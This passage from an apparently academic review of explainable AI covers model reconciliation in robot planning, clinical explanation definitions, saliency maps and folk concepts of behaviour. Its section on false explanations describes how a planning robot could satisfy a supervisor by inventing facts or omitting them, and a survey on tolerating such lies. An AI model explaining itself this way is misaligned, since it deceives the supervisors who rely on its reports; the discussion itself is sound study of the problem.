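| only the blueprint | 4 | no route | 9 | corridor |
| corridor blocked | ∞ | no route | 9 | yard |
| corridor blocked, wall down | ∞ | 6 | 9 | gap |
| corridor blocked, rubble behind the wall | ∞ | no route | 9 | yard |
| all three facts | ∞ | ∞ | 9 | yard |

The fact about the corridor still satisfies the supervisor at first. But if a photograph later shows that the wall is down, the supervisor will think the robot wasted 3 minutes, and the explanation will no longer satisfy them.

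Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of complete explanation. A *model patch explanation* transfers every difference, here all three facts. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal, here the blocked corridor alone. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that keeps the plan optimal whichever of the remaining differences the human learns about later, here the blocked corridor and the rubble behind the wall. A supervisor who believes the wall is standing will see no point in being told about the rubble, so a minimally monotonic explanation may seem padded.

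The smallest explanation can be overturned in this way only if the models differ in at least three facts. If they differ in two and the explanation supplies one, learning the other gives the supervisor the robot's own model, in which the plan is optimal by definition.

The original paper uses the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. A user who does not know this sees no reason for the tucking step. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered body, the plan looks wrong again, because the user does not know that tucking the arm automatically lowers the body. The minimally monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. This explanation does not contain the smallest one, since it omits the requirement for a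 tucked arm.

To find the smallest explanation, the software starts from M_H and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, each time checking whether π\* has become optimal. On standard test problems about stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations contained two or three facts and the monotonic ones three to five. But finding the smallest explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP.

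### Testing the framework on people

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people, using maps of a damaged building. In the first of two studies, 22 students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one. They had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available.

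Twelve of the students got no further instructions and mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told, but the maps differed in few places and nobody was in a hurry. The study is weak evidence that people naturally explain by correcting someone's model, because the researchers had shown the students how to annotate a map. Many students also added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with other routes' costs.

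In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor. They saw the robot's plan on a map that might be out of date and judged whether it was the best plan or just a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly. They could also tell when an incomplete explanation had shown only that the plan would work. The study compared only different sets of map corrections, so it does not show whether corrections work better than another kind of explanation, such as a sentence comparing two routes.

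The theory is less accurate about when people asked for explanations. In the published version, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues report that participants did not ask for an explanation in about 40 percent of cases where the plan looked worse than another route on their map. Participants asked for one in about a third of cases where the plan was already the best on their map, and received an empty explanation because there was nothing to correct. The researchers attribute this to the limits of people's reasoning and to a scoring system that rewarded caution.

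A planner can also avoid explaining itself by choosing the plan the human expects. In these problems, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the plans people expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

### Whose model the software corrects

The participants' "mental model" in these studies was a map that the researchers had drawn, so the software had a perfect copy of it. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) concede that this is unusual and write that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the language of planning models). M_H is the robot's estimate of what the person believes, or in Norman's notation C(M(t)), a model of the user's mental model, M(t). The mathematics therefore guarantees only that the explanation would satisfy a person whose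 beliefs match that estimate.

A rescue team that starts with a shared blueprint has good grounds for its estimate of a person's model. The muddled beliefs of Norman's calculator users would be much harder to write down.

The definition also assumes that the person can find the optimal plan as well as the planner can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, grants that people are not perfectly rational but cites studies in which the explanations were still useful. Sreedharan and colleagues offer two ways to relax the assumption. The person might accept any plan whose cost is within a small margin of the best, or might ask why the robot rejected one particular alternative. In the second case, the explanation only has to show that the robot's plan is better than that alternative. This seems closer to how people reason. Johnson-Laird's participants often made mistakes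 when they had to consider two arrangements of a table, and few supervisors will compare a plan with every possible route.

### When the robot is unsure what the person believes

Sreedharan and colleagues also drop the assumption that M_H is known exactly. They label some of its facts as possible and give each a probability. k such facts give 2^k candidate models. A *conformant explanation* makes the plan optimal in all of them.

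Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor is aware that the east wall is down. Mentioning only the corridor would satisfy a supervisor who thinks the wall is standing, but not one who knows it is down. Mentioning both the corridor and the rubble behind the wall would satisfy either supervisor.

The software avoids checking every candidate by building the most permissive model, in which everything that might help a plan is true, and the most restrictive one, in which everything that might hinder a plan is true. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and workable in the restrictive one, no candidate allows a better plan. For 16 candidates, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for checking them separately. The same method can produce one explanation for several people who believe different things.

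Conformant explanations can include things the person already knows. With a *conditional explanation*, the robot avoids this by first asking what the person knows. If the supervisor does not know that the wall is down, the robot only needs to mention the corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this takes advantage of the person's ignorance and that one could see it as lying by omission.

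*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) replaces the list of candidates with a probability distribution over the person's beliefs and requires only that an explanation make its conclusion more probable. It leaves open how to obtain the distribution.

Language models can remove the need for a written M_H. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect the user of an assistive robot to supply an entire mental model. In its system, a language model receives the user's question and the robot's records of objects and surroundings, then predicts where the user and the robot disagree. The system can also explain things other than why a plan is best, such as a disagreement about the initial state. But without a written M_H, nobody can prove that the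 correction is sufficient. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gives language models a smaller role, translating the user's questions into a formal language and the formal explanations back into ordinary sentences, while specialised algorithms do the planning.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) defines explanation for beliefs in general, including beliefs about what others believe. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to oneself and others. In the paper's example, Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof, and one night rain comes through the hole and wets the floor. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom saw the rain but doesn't know about the hole because he has been away. Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him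 that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole.

In symbols, α explains β to person i when:

```
[α]_i ( B_i β  ∧  ¬B_i ⊥ )
```

B_i β means that i believes β, ⊥ is a contradiction, and [α]_i means "after i has revised their beliefs to accept α". So α explains β to Bob if accepting α leads him to believe β without making his beliefs contradictory. The definition involves revising beliefs rather than just adding to them because an explanation may contradict what the person already believed, such as Bob's belief that it had not rained.

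Mary can only choose an explanation that she thinks would work for Bob. If she confuses Bob with Tom, she will tell Bob about the hole, which he already knows about, and he still won't understand why the floor is wet. Shvo and colleagues call her beliefs adequate if the explanations she thinks would work for Bob are exactly those that would. The notation can also express more deeply nested beliefs, such as what Mary believes Tom believes would explain the wet floor to Bob. Explanations can also be about beliefs. If Bob asks why Tom doesn't know that the floor is wet, Mary can answer that Tom thinks the roof is sound.

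The definition has a gap when the listener already believes what is being explained. Bob and Tom both start out believing that the floor is dry, so the explanation has to convince them that it is wet. But if Bob has already stepped in the puddle, he believes β before Mary speaks. Almost anything she tells him, such as that it is Tuesday, then meets the definition, because he still believes that the floor is wet and his beliefs remain consistent. The formula describes how to convince Bob that the floor is wet, but he wants to know why it is wet. Model reconciliation has a similar gap, so participants who asked about a plan that already looked best received an empty explanation.

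*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) connects the two approaches through a logic of action that separates what is true from what an agent knows. It covers agents with partial knowledge or false beliefs and allows the user to correct the system's model. For example, a supervisor who has just had the corridor cleared would need to correct the robot's outdated map.

### False explanations that satisfy the listener

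In model reconciliation, every change to the person's model must agree with the robot's model, but a false change can also satisfy the person. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an example in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* of what happens without this rule. A supervisor asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why it isn't using the door that leads there directly from the engine room. A truthful explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead claim that the door does not exist, which denies part of its own model, or that rubble blocks the door, which makes something up. Either lie makes the robot's plan look like the best one with one correction instead of two, so a search for the shortest explanation would prefer lying.

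Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop the robot's model from the definition and require only that the plan end up optimal in the human's model. The same method could therefore justify a bad plan. They stress that a designer would have to program such deception deliberately, and that inventing facts requires a much larger search than selecting true ones. Omission requires neither, because it is part of every minimal explanation. The supervisor who hears only about the corridor still believes that the east wall is standing, and may rely on that belief when sending in the next team.

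An earlier survey suggests that many people would tolerate such lies in some circumstances. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people about a search-and-rescue team in which one member gives a short false reason for a route because the true one would take longer to explain. About 60 percent approved when a human told the lie to a robot. When the listener was human, approval disappeared once participants learned that the listener would find out. Participants judged the lie as the liar or as an observer, but not as the one deceived.

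Shvo and colleagues deal with the problem by making truthfulness a separate condition, which requires the explainer to believe α. Mary could make Bob believe that the floor is wet by telling him that Tom had poured water on it, but her explanation would not be truthful because she does not believe that Tom did so. In both accounts, an explanation is truthful if it agrees with what the explainer believes. If someone has cleared the corridor since the robot last updated its map, the robot's explanation can be false even though it is truthful in this sense and satisfies the supervisor.

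## Explanation for a clinical team: the purpose, audience and language definition

Model reconciliation requires a written estimate of what the listener believes, which a hospital doesn't have for its doctors or patients. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) proposes a definition that requires only a description of who the listeners are, what the explanation is for, and what form of expression suits them.

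Merry and colleagues observed that clinicians had been slow to adopt AI models despite years of work on explaining them. They partly blamed definitions of explanation that start from difficulties in AI research rather than from what people in a clinic are trying to do.

### The argument from teamwork

Merry and colleagues start from the claim that an AI can count as a member of a team. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long credited software with some agency, and people already talk to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Merry and colleagues compare the AI's place in a team to that of a member of a racing pit crew, who has a defined role and has to exchange good information with the others. They do not think this gives a machine the moral agency of a person, and crediting it with that agency might let people hand over their own responsibility.

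Teams tend to work better when their members share mental models of the task, the equipment, one another's skills, and who is responsible for what. These models may overlap only partly, so that each pair in a team of three agrees about something but nothing is common to all three. Some gaps are more dangerous than others. If two nurses each think the other is checking the blood supply, nobody checks it, but if each thinks it is their own job, it gets checked twice.

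To learn what is in a colleague's mental model, researchers have to elicit it, and they adapt the method to the team and its work. Merry and colleagues compare this to explaining an AI, because in both cases someone wants to know how another member of the team reaches conclusions, so that they can work together and catch mistakes. They argue that explanation, like elicitation, has to suit its context.

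In this argument, the mental model belongs to the AI, and the explanation is the result of eliciting it. In the music recommender and DARPA studies, researchers instead elicited the user's mental model to find out whether an explanation had worked.

### A chain of synonyms

Merry and colleagues also argue that existing definitions leave out the context. Their main example is *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, which describes an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision-maker. It must be both "an accurate proxy of the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans". The survey treats comprehensibility as a synonym for interpretability, which it defines as providing meaning "in understandable terms". It does not formally define "understandable" or specify who has to understand the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's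 definition also relies on the word "understandable".

This criticism is a little harsh. The survey lists the user's expertise among the dimensions of interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for something similar. But neither includes it in the definition itself, so a researcher could satisfy the definition without naming a user.

Merry and colleagues connect this gap to the kind of method that researchers build. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and Monreale, 2018) introduced LORE, which explains a single decision of any black box. Like LIME, LORE fits a simple model that imitates the black box on artificial cases similar to the real one, but it presents the result as a rule that accounts for the decision, along with changes to the case that would have led to a different decision. The procedure is the same for a medical model as for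 a model of house prices, and it does not depend on who will read the rule.

### The definitions

Merry and colleagues want their own definitions to apply equally to mental models and computer models:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Model | a simplified representation of something that helps people understand, predict and possibly control it |
| Explanation of a model | an expression of the model in a different medium that people can share |
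| Accurate expression | one from which somebody could accurately reproduce the model's results, perhaps with some further calculation or reasoning |
| Purpose | the goal for which people created the model and the explanation |
| Audience | the people the model is for, who will also receive the explanation |
| Language | the form of the explanation, which may be words, charts, formulas or physical objects |
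| Context | the purpose, audience and language together |
| Good explanation | an accurate expression of the model, in language the audience can understand, that helps achieve the purpose |
| Explainable model | a model for which somebody could create a good explanation |

Accuracy here means accuracy about the model rather than the world, so it corresponds to faithfulness. An accurate explanation of a bad model may reveal that the model is bad.

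Merry and colleagues' definition of a good explanation specifies who must understand, but like their predecessors, they don't define understanding. Including the purpose in the definition makes up for some of this, because researchers can measure whether an explanation helped to achieve it. They give the example of a professor who lectures on structural engineering. Depending on her aim, one could judge the lectures by exam results, by how many of her students' bridges fall down in the next 50 years, or by how many students stay on for postgraduate study.

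The definition of an audience is too narrow if taken literally. A bank's lending model is for the bank's staff, so the definition would exclude a rejected applicant or a regulator. Merry and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they discuss what proof a regulator might need that a model does not discriminate.

They apply the definitions to a regression, a kind of model that many researchers consider explainable by nature. It multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

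```
y = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bn·xn
```

For people with statistical training who know what the factors stand for, the formula and its margins of error are a good explanation of which factors have a linear relationship with the outcome. But a patient who has just learned that they are at high risk of heart disease, and wants to know what to change in their life, needs a doctor to interpret the formula. This contradicts the idea that the model is inherently explainable. Even statisticians probably could not understand a regression with 10,000 terms and many complex interactions unless somebody found a better way to present it.

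### Heart-risk charts and operating-room cards

The paper applies the definitions to three examples from medicine:

| | Heart-risk charts | LYNA | Operating-room study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | a formula that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease | a neural network that looks for cancer in images of lymph nodes | staff members' mental models of who does what, and when |
| Explanation | colour-coded charts | marked regions on the image | the results of a card sort |
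| Purpose | better care for patients at risk | finding cancer, and perhaps learning why a region looks cancerous | surgery without errors |
| Audience | family doctors and patients | pathologists | the surgical team and the researchers |

The charts, from a New Zealand handbook for family doctors, fit the definition best. A doctor looks up the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, and smoking and diabetes status, then reads the risk from the colour of a square. Patients who smoke can also look up the square for non-smokers and see how much lower the model's prediction would be.

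The charts show the formula's result only as a band, such as 2.5 to 5 percent. Merry and colleagues accept this, because an explanation can be less precise than the model and still be accurate. Whether the lost precision matters depends on the purpose. A patient who almost halves their risk, from 4.9 to 2.6 percent, sees no change on the chart, which is discouraging if the purpose is to get people to change their habits. Merry and colleagues suggest testing the charts by studying whether people use and understand them, and by running a trial that measures patients' health. A trial that compared the charts with ordinary care would not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of having a prediction at all.

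For the operating-room study, Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, recruited 20 teams of six, each with two surgeons, two anaesthetic staff and two nurses. Before each of two simulated abdominal operations, the team members separately sorted 20 cards with tasks such as "check blood availability". They put the tasks in order and chose which of the three professional groups was primarily responsible for each. The researchers then compared every pair of colleagues on every task:

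```
similarity in order = 1 − (difference in position ÷ 19)
```

If one person put a task third and another put it eighth, their similarity was 1 − 5/19, or 74 percent. The average was 87 percent, but two people who shuffled the cards at random would average about 65 percent. The lowest score, 57 percent, was for when to inform the intensive care unit about a patient with a stab wound. Most surgeons wanted to do this at the start, and most of the others in the second half of the operation.

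Agreement about responsibility averaged 70 percent, but fell to 38 or 39 percent for checking that the patient was best positioned on the table. Each of the three groups tended to name itself as responsible. This is the safer kind of disagreement, like that between the two nurses who both check the blood supply.

The results would clearly help a surgical team to clarify its roles. It is less clear whether they accurately express anyone's mental model. The cards record what a surgeon expects to happen in one planned operation, but not what the surgeon would do if the patient suddenly started bleeding. As Norman pointed out, nobody can observe a mental model directly, so nobody can compare the sorted cards with it.

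### Whether marked regions explain anything

LYNA, the Lymph Node Assistant, is a harder test of the definitions. Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018) developed the system at Google and describe how it marks slides in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*. The network estimates how likely each small area of a slide is to contain tumour, and the software turns these estimates into a list of suspicious regions. It outlines high-confidence regions in cyan and moderate-confidence regions in green. To avoid distracting the pathologist, it shows green regions only when there are fewer than three cyan ones, and then only enough to bring the total to three.

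These markings are LYNA's output with some of the less certain regions removed, though Merry and colleagues call them accurate representations of the areas LYNA has detected. Anyone can "reproduce" the results for a slide by copying its outlines, and in that sense every output would count as its own explanation.

The requirement is meaningful only if it covers slides that the pathologist has not yet seen with markings. In that case the outlines do not meet it, because they show where LYNA found something suspicious but not what made it suspicious. Pathologists could guess where the next outlines will be by looking for cancer themselves, but this would work only where LYNA is right. Steiner and colleagues noticed that several false alarms on one slide often had the same cause, such as out-of-focus immune cells. Telling pathologists this would be closer to an explanation than the outlines are,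 because it would help them predict LYNA's mistakes.

The outlines are still useful. Six pathologists reviewed 70 slides with and without them, at least four weeks apart. They detected 91 percent of micrometastases (tumours between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across) with the outlines and 83 percent without. On slides with micrometastases, they took an average of 61 seconds per slide instead of 116. LYNA's outlines are therefore in a language that pathologists understand and help to achieve the purpose, so they meet every part of the definition except accurate expression. Without that part, any sufficiently helpful answer would count as a good explanation.

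Merry and colleagues partly recognise the problem, noting that the research on LYNA does not make clear whether the goal is only to find cancer or also to understand why a region looks cancerous. For the second goal, they suggest checking whether the tool leads scientists to new hypotheses about how cancer spreads. Newer tools have not moved far in that direction. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* describes a commercial lymph-node assistant that also marks tumour locations with heatmap overlays, and notes that concerns about trust still limit the use of such tools in clinics.

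However, strictly requiring an explanation to reproduce the model's results would exclude too much. LIME and LORE would fail because their simple formulas and rules hold only for cases close to the one they explain. For a large neural network, perhaps only a copy of the network would pass, and no audience could understand that. Merry and colleagues loosen the requirement when they discuss different purposes. A regulator looking for discrimination may insist on an explanation that comes directly from the model, while a scientist looking for hypotheses can use an approximation and test the results in other ways. The definition would be more consistent if it required an explanation to reproduce the model's results as closely as its purpose requires. The heart-risk charts already meet that standard for a doctor who only needs to know a patient's risk band.

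### What mental models contribute to the wording

None of the definitions contains the words "mental model". The abstract of Merry's 2021 talk at the University of Auckland calls the definition "mental-models inspired", which is fair. The professor's lectures would have been enough to suggest that an explanation needs a purpose, an audience and a suitable language. Janiesch, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that a good explanation depends on goals, stakeholders and context, and they mention the alignment of mental models only as a source of general guidance.

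The definition also leaves out the explainee's mental model. Suppose one patient believes heart disease is purely hereditary and another believes only smokers get it. They belong to the same audience and receive the same chart, but the first may see no point in giving up smoking and the second may ignore their blood pressure. The definition gives a doctor no reason to find out what each patient believes.

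Merry and colleagues could have used the theory to say that an audience understands an explanation when it leaves them with a mental model that lets them draw the inferences the purpose requires. Researchers could then test whether an explanation is "understandable", for example by asking patients what would happen to their risk if they stopped smoking.

Research on teams also gives reason to doubt that an explanation must allow somebody to reproduce the model's results. Merry and colleagues themselves cite work suggesting that complete overlap between team members' mental models may be neither necessary nor ideal. A surgeon can explain a change of plan to a nurse without enabling the nurse to make all the surgeon's decisions.

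In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied 20 pairs of people in a video game where one person had descriptions of the targets and the other had the better binoculars. They counted 1,447 discrepancies between the partners' mental models. Most were omissions, in which one person lacked a belief that the other held, and false beliefs were rare. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that a team may tolerate omissions if its members can get information from one another when they need it, which would make choosing what to share more important than sharing everything.

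### Whether the AI has to be a team member

None of the three cases depends on treating an AI as a team member. The definitions apply even to the formula behind the heart-risk charts, which has no agency in any ordinary sense. The parallel with elicitation requires only that people rely on something whose workings they cannot see. One important difference is that a human colleague can usually answer a follow-up question and notice when the listener looks puzzled.

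The premise that an AI is a team member matters mainly because the benefits of shared mental models in human teams might then extend to teams that include an AI. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review by Andrews and colleagues, examines this possibility and, like Merry and colleagues, compares explaining an AI with eliciting its mental model.

There is fairly good evidence that human teams perform better when their members share mental models. The review describes a field study of 71 military combat teams in which the similarity of members' mental models predicted team performance. For teams of humans and AI systems, Andrews and colleagues found no quantitative link between shared mental models and better performance, and no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI. One experiment relied on people's own ratings of how much understanding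 they shared with a virtual character. In another, robots that shared a model with one another were more helpful to the team, but the researchers did not measure the mental model of the human working with them.

Later studies have not closed this gap. *Let's Think Together!* reports on teams that allocated scarce resources in a simulated emergency. People in mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less than their human ones and felt less sense of thinking as a team, and the similarity of their mental models varied inconsistently. The 2025 review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* notes that such research was limited because nobody could evaluate the agents' mental models.

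Simply believing that a teammate is an AI may also harm a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member performed worse overall than all-human teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference was not significant on easy tasks. Because an expert was in control, the result is hard to attribute to poor software, and a better explanation of the software would not have addressed the cause.

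*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) nevertheless builds on the premise. It repeats the phrase "team member with agency" and makes shared mental models the psychological goal of explainable AI, but it supports that goal with research on human teams.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, distinguish more carefully between the mental models of humans, the representations inside machines, and whether the actions of the two fit together. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. They also argue that people and agents can have the same files and still lack a shared basis for action, because a plan may stay in the files after circumstances have changed. Their framework draws on studies of two teams and their own work with agents, and they have not yet tested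 it. But it suggests that specifying the context once, when designing the explanation, will not be enough for long projects.

Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an AI could not take part in an interview. Language models now can, which makes the comparison with a colleague more natural. But Lindley and colleagues cite research in which language models did less than people to check that the other party had understood, and seemed to assume common ground.

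Human colleagues can adjust to each other until their expectations match. But where the AI's behaviour is fixed, as Andrews and colleagues point out, there is a correct set of expectations and the human has to learn it.

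## Explanation as a change in what people expect the AI to do

When an AI's behaviour is fixed, a person's expectations about it are either right or wrong, and researchers can check them one case at a time. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) build a definition on this in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, describing understanding as a match between the AI's mapping from inputs to outputs and the person's mental model of that mapping. A good explanation brings the mental model closer to the AI's actual mapping.

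Schrills and Franke also wanted to measure congruence, but they meant congruence between the user's mental model and the system's inner workings, which may be impossible to extract from a neural network. Yang and colleagues need only the AI's answers. By their definition, someone who can predict the AI's answer to every input understands it completely, whatever they believe about how it works inside.

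### Starting from one's own answer

Yang and colleagues propose that when people know nothing about an AI's views, they expect it to agree with them, much as they would expect a stranger to. An explanation can then change that expectation, depending on how it compares with the explanation they would have given.

The explanations in question are saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. A saliency map gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much it mattered to the AI's answer. Suppose x is a picture, c is one of the answers the AI might have given, and e is the saliency map. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the person's belief that the AI answered c:

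```
                      p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)
P(c | e, x)  =  -----------------------------------
                sum over c′ of p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)
```

The prior, P(c | x), is the probability the person gives to answer c before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), represents how readily the person would have offered this map as the reason for answering c. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every available answer, so that the final probabilities sum to 1.

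The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the one people would draw for that answer:

```
p(e | c, x)  =  λ × exp( −λ × (1 − similarity) )
```

The similarity is 1 if both maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they do not overlap. To calculate it, the researchers multiply the two maps' values at each pixel and add up the products. They then divide the total by the size of each map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people generalise less and less from one thing to another as the two become less alike. λ sets how steep this decline is and is the only number the researchers adjust to fit the data.

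In one of the study's trials, the possible answers were "toaster" and "quill". People who saw only the picture leaned towards "toaster", while people who also saw the AI's map correctly concluded that the AI had answered "quill". An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a person starts out 80 percent sure that the AI answered "toaster". They would highlight the top two quarters of the picture to justify "toaster" and the bottom two to justify "quill". The AI's map highlights both bottom quarters and the top right one, all equally.

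```
similarity to the toaster drawing  =  1 / (√2 × √3)  =  0.41
similarity to the quill drawing    =  2 / (√2 × √3)  =  0.82

With λ = 5:
likelihood for toaster  =  5 × exp(−5 × 0.59)  =  0.26
likelihood for quill    =  5 × exp(−5 × 0.18)  =  2.0

P(quill)  =  (2.0 × 0.2) / (2.0 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8)  =  0.66
```

The person's belief in quill rises from 20 to 66 percent. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the result, so it doesn't matter that one of them is greater than 1. This ratio depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so a map that resembles both drawings equally, whether closely or hardly at all, doesn't change the person's belief. Such a map could be perfectly faithful to the AI and still explain nothing to this person, because the formula doesn't include faithfulness.

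### Predicting an image classifier

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures and a neural network called ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each picture, participants chose which of two labels they thought the AI had given. One was always the correct label. The other was the AI's actual answer if it had made a mistake, or the label it was most likely to confuse with the correct one if it had not. Forty-one people saw only the pictures, and 46 also saw saliency maps. The paper's regression results imply these rates of correct prediction:

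| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 86% | 33% |
| Picture and saliency map | 83% | 47% |

People without maps expected the AI to be correct in 73 percent of trials. Maps helped people spot the AI's mistakes, but their predictions for the pictures it got wrong were still slightly worse than chance. For 33 of the 89 pictures, the map made people's predictions less accurate.

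To test whether their formula could account for these answers, the researchers asked other people to outline the parts of each picture that mattered for one label or the other. They used the averages of these outlines as the maps people would have drawn, and the answers of the group without saliency maps as the prior. Across the pictures, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with how well people predicted the AI. This correlation overstates the formula's success, because the prior alone separates most of the pictures where people did well from those where they did badly.

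A comparison with three rival models is more informative. One used only the prior, without the saliency map. Another compared the maps by adding up the differences between individual pixels. The third replaced Shepard's curve with one in which a closer match did not always count as stronger evidence. For pictures that were not used in fitting, the full formula predicted people's answers better than any of the rivals, although the pixel-by-pixel version came fairly close. The study is therefore good evidence that people compare an AI's explanation with their own expectations, but weaker evidence for this measure of similarity.

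The drawings are a weak point. For the correct label, people only had to enclose the object, but for the other label, people had to mark what they believed "the robot" had attended to. The researchers also discarded the drawings of 95 of the 160 people who outlined the correct label, because they differed too much from the rest. The averages may therefore overstate how much people agree about what a good reason looks like.

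The 73 percent figure also doesn't prove that people project their own beliefs onto the AI. The participants found the pictures easy, so they would have given the same answers if they had just assumed that the AI was usually right.

### A mental model that survives new evidence

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, also judge an explanation by the expectations it produces. For them, an explanation succeeds if the explainee's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the AI do not contradict it. They compare such a model to the belief that a ball hidden under a cup still exists, which agrees with what people see when they lift the cup.

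After a contradiction, the explainee can revise their mental model, ask about another case and try again. Jacovi and colleagues count the whole exchange as the explanation. Nobody can check every case, so people have to decide when to stop searching, and Jacovi and colleagues leave that decision to society or regulators. They regard faithfulness as useful for coherence but not necessary, since people accept explanations from one another every day without a guarantee that they are correct.

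To predict where contradictions will arise, Jacovi and colleagues draw on folk concepts of behaviour, the categories people ordinarily use to explain one another's actions. People also apply these categories to things that are not human. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. Jacovi and colleagues take no position on whether an AI has anything like beliefs. They assume only that explainees tend to think as if it did.

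The paper illustrates the concepts with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so the car was going too fast when a bump threw it off the road.

| Folk concept | Meaning | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | how the actor takes the world to be | the software takes the speed limit to be 50 km/h |
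| Representation cause | something that led the actor to see it that way | the sign, the camera and the debris |
| External cause | something that affected the outcome but not the representation | the bump |
| Contrast case | a similar situation that turned out differently | a week earlier, the camera was clean and the car drove at 20 km/h |

If an explanation leaves one of these out, the explainee will probably guess at it. Someone who hears only about the debris might think the software detected no sign. They would then expect a car with a dirty camera to go too fast wherever there is a sign, even where the software would misread the sign as a lower limit and slow the car down.

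### What highlighting leaves to the reader

Feature highlighting leaves large gaps of this kind. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights the word "Mexican". The highlight identifies a representation cause, because changing the word would change how the program represents the review. But it does not show how the program interprets the word or which replacement would make a difference.

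One reader may assume that the program responds to the nationality and think of "Best Indian I've ever had!" as the contrast case. Another may assume that it responds to the type of food and think of "Best fish I've ever had!" Both have seen the same explanation, but they will make different predictions about other reviews, and at least one is likely to be wrong. More faithful highlighting would not solve this problem, since the highlighted word may already be the right one.

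Methods that report which concepts an AI has detected have the opposite gap, because they describe the AI's internal representation but not its cause. For example, such a method might reveal that an image classifier detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat. If the classifier had mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers, the explainee would be surprised by its answer to a photograph of grass with no cat.

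Jacovi and colleagues reach these diagnoses by imagining how an explainee would reason, without testing real ones. An experiment with chest X-rays in *GANterfactual* (2022) gives some support to their point about highlighting. An AI classified the X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and its answer depended heavily on how cloudy certain areas of the lungs were. Some participants saw highlighting from LIME or a similar method, which marked much the same areas whether they were cloudy or clear, because those were the places where the difference mattered. Others saw counterfactual images, in which the software had made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and were significantly better at predicting the AI's classification of 12 images. Unlike the highlighting, the counterfactual images showed what the AI was looking for in those areas and what would count as a contrast.

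### Two possibilities instead of one

The psychologist Ruth Byrne has a more general account of why a counterfactual might tell people more. It applies Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason by building mental models of possibilities. Suppose an app judges whether people have drunk too much to drive legally. It could explain its decision about Elliot with a causal statement, "he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach", or with a counterfactual, "if his stomach had been empty, he would have been over the limit". According to Byrne, these bring different possibilities to mind at first:

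```
causal:          full stomach     under the limit

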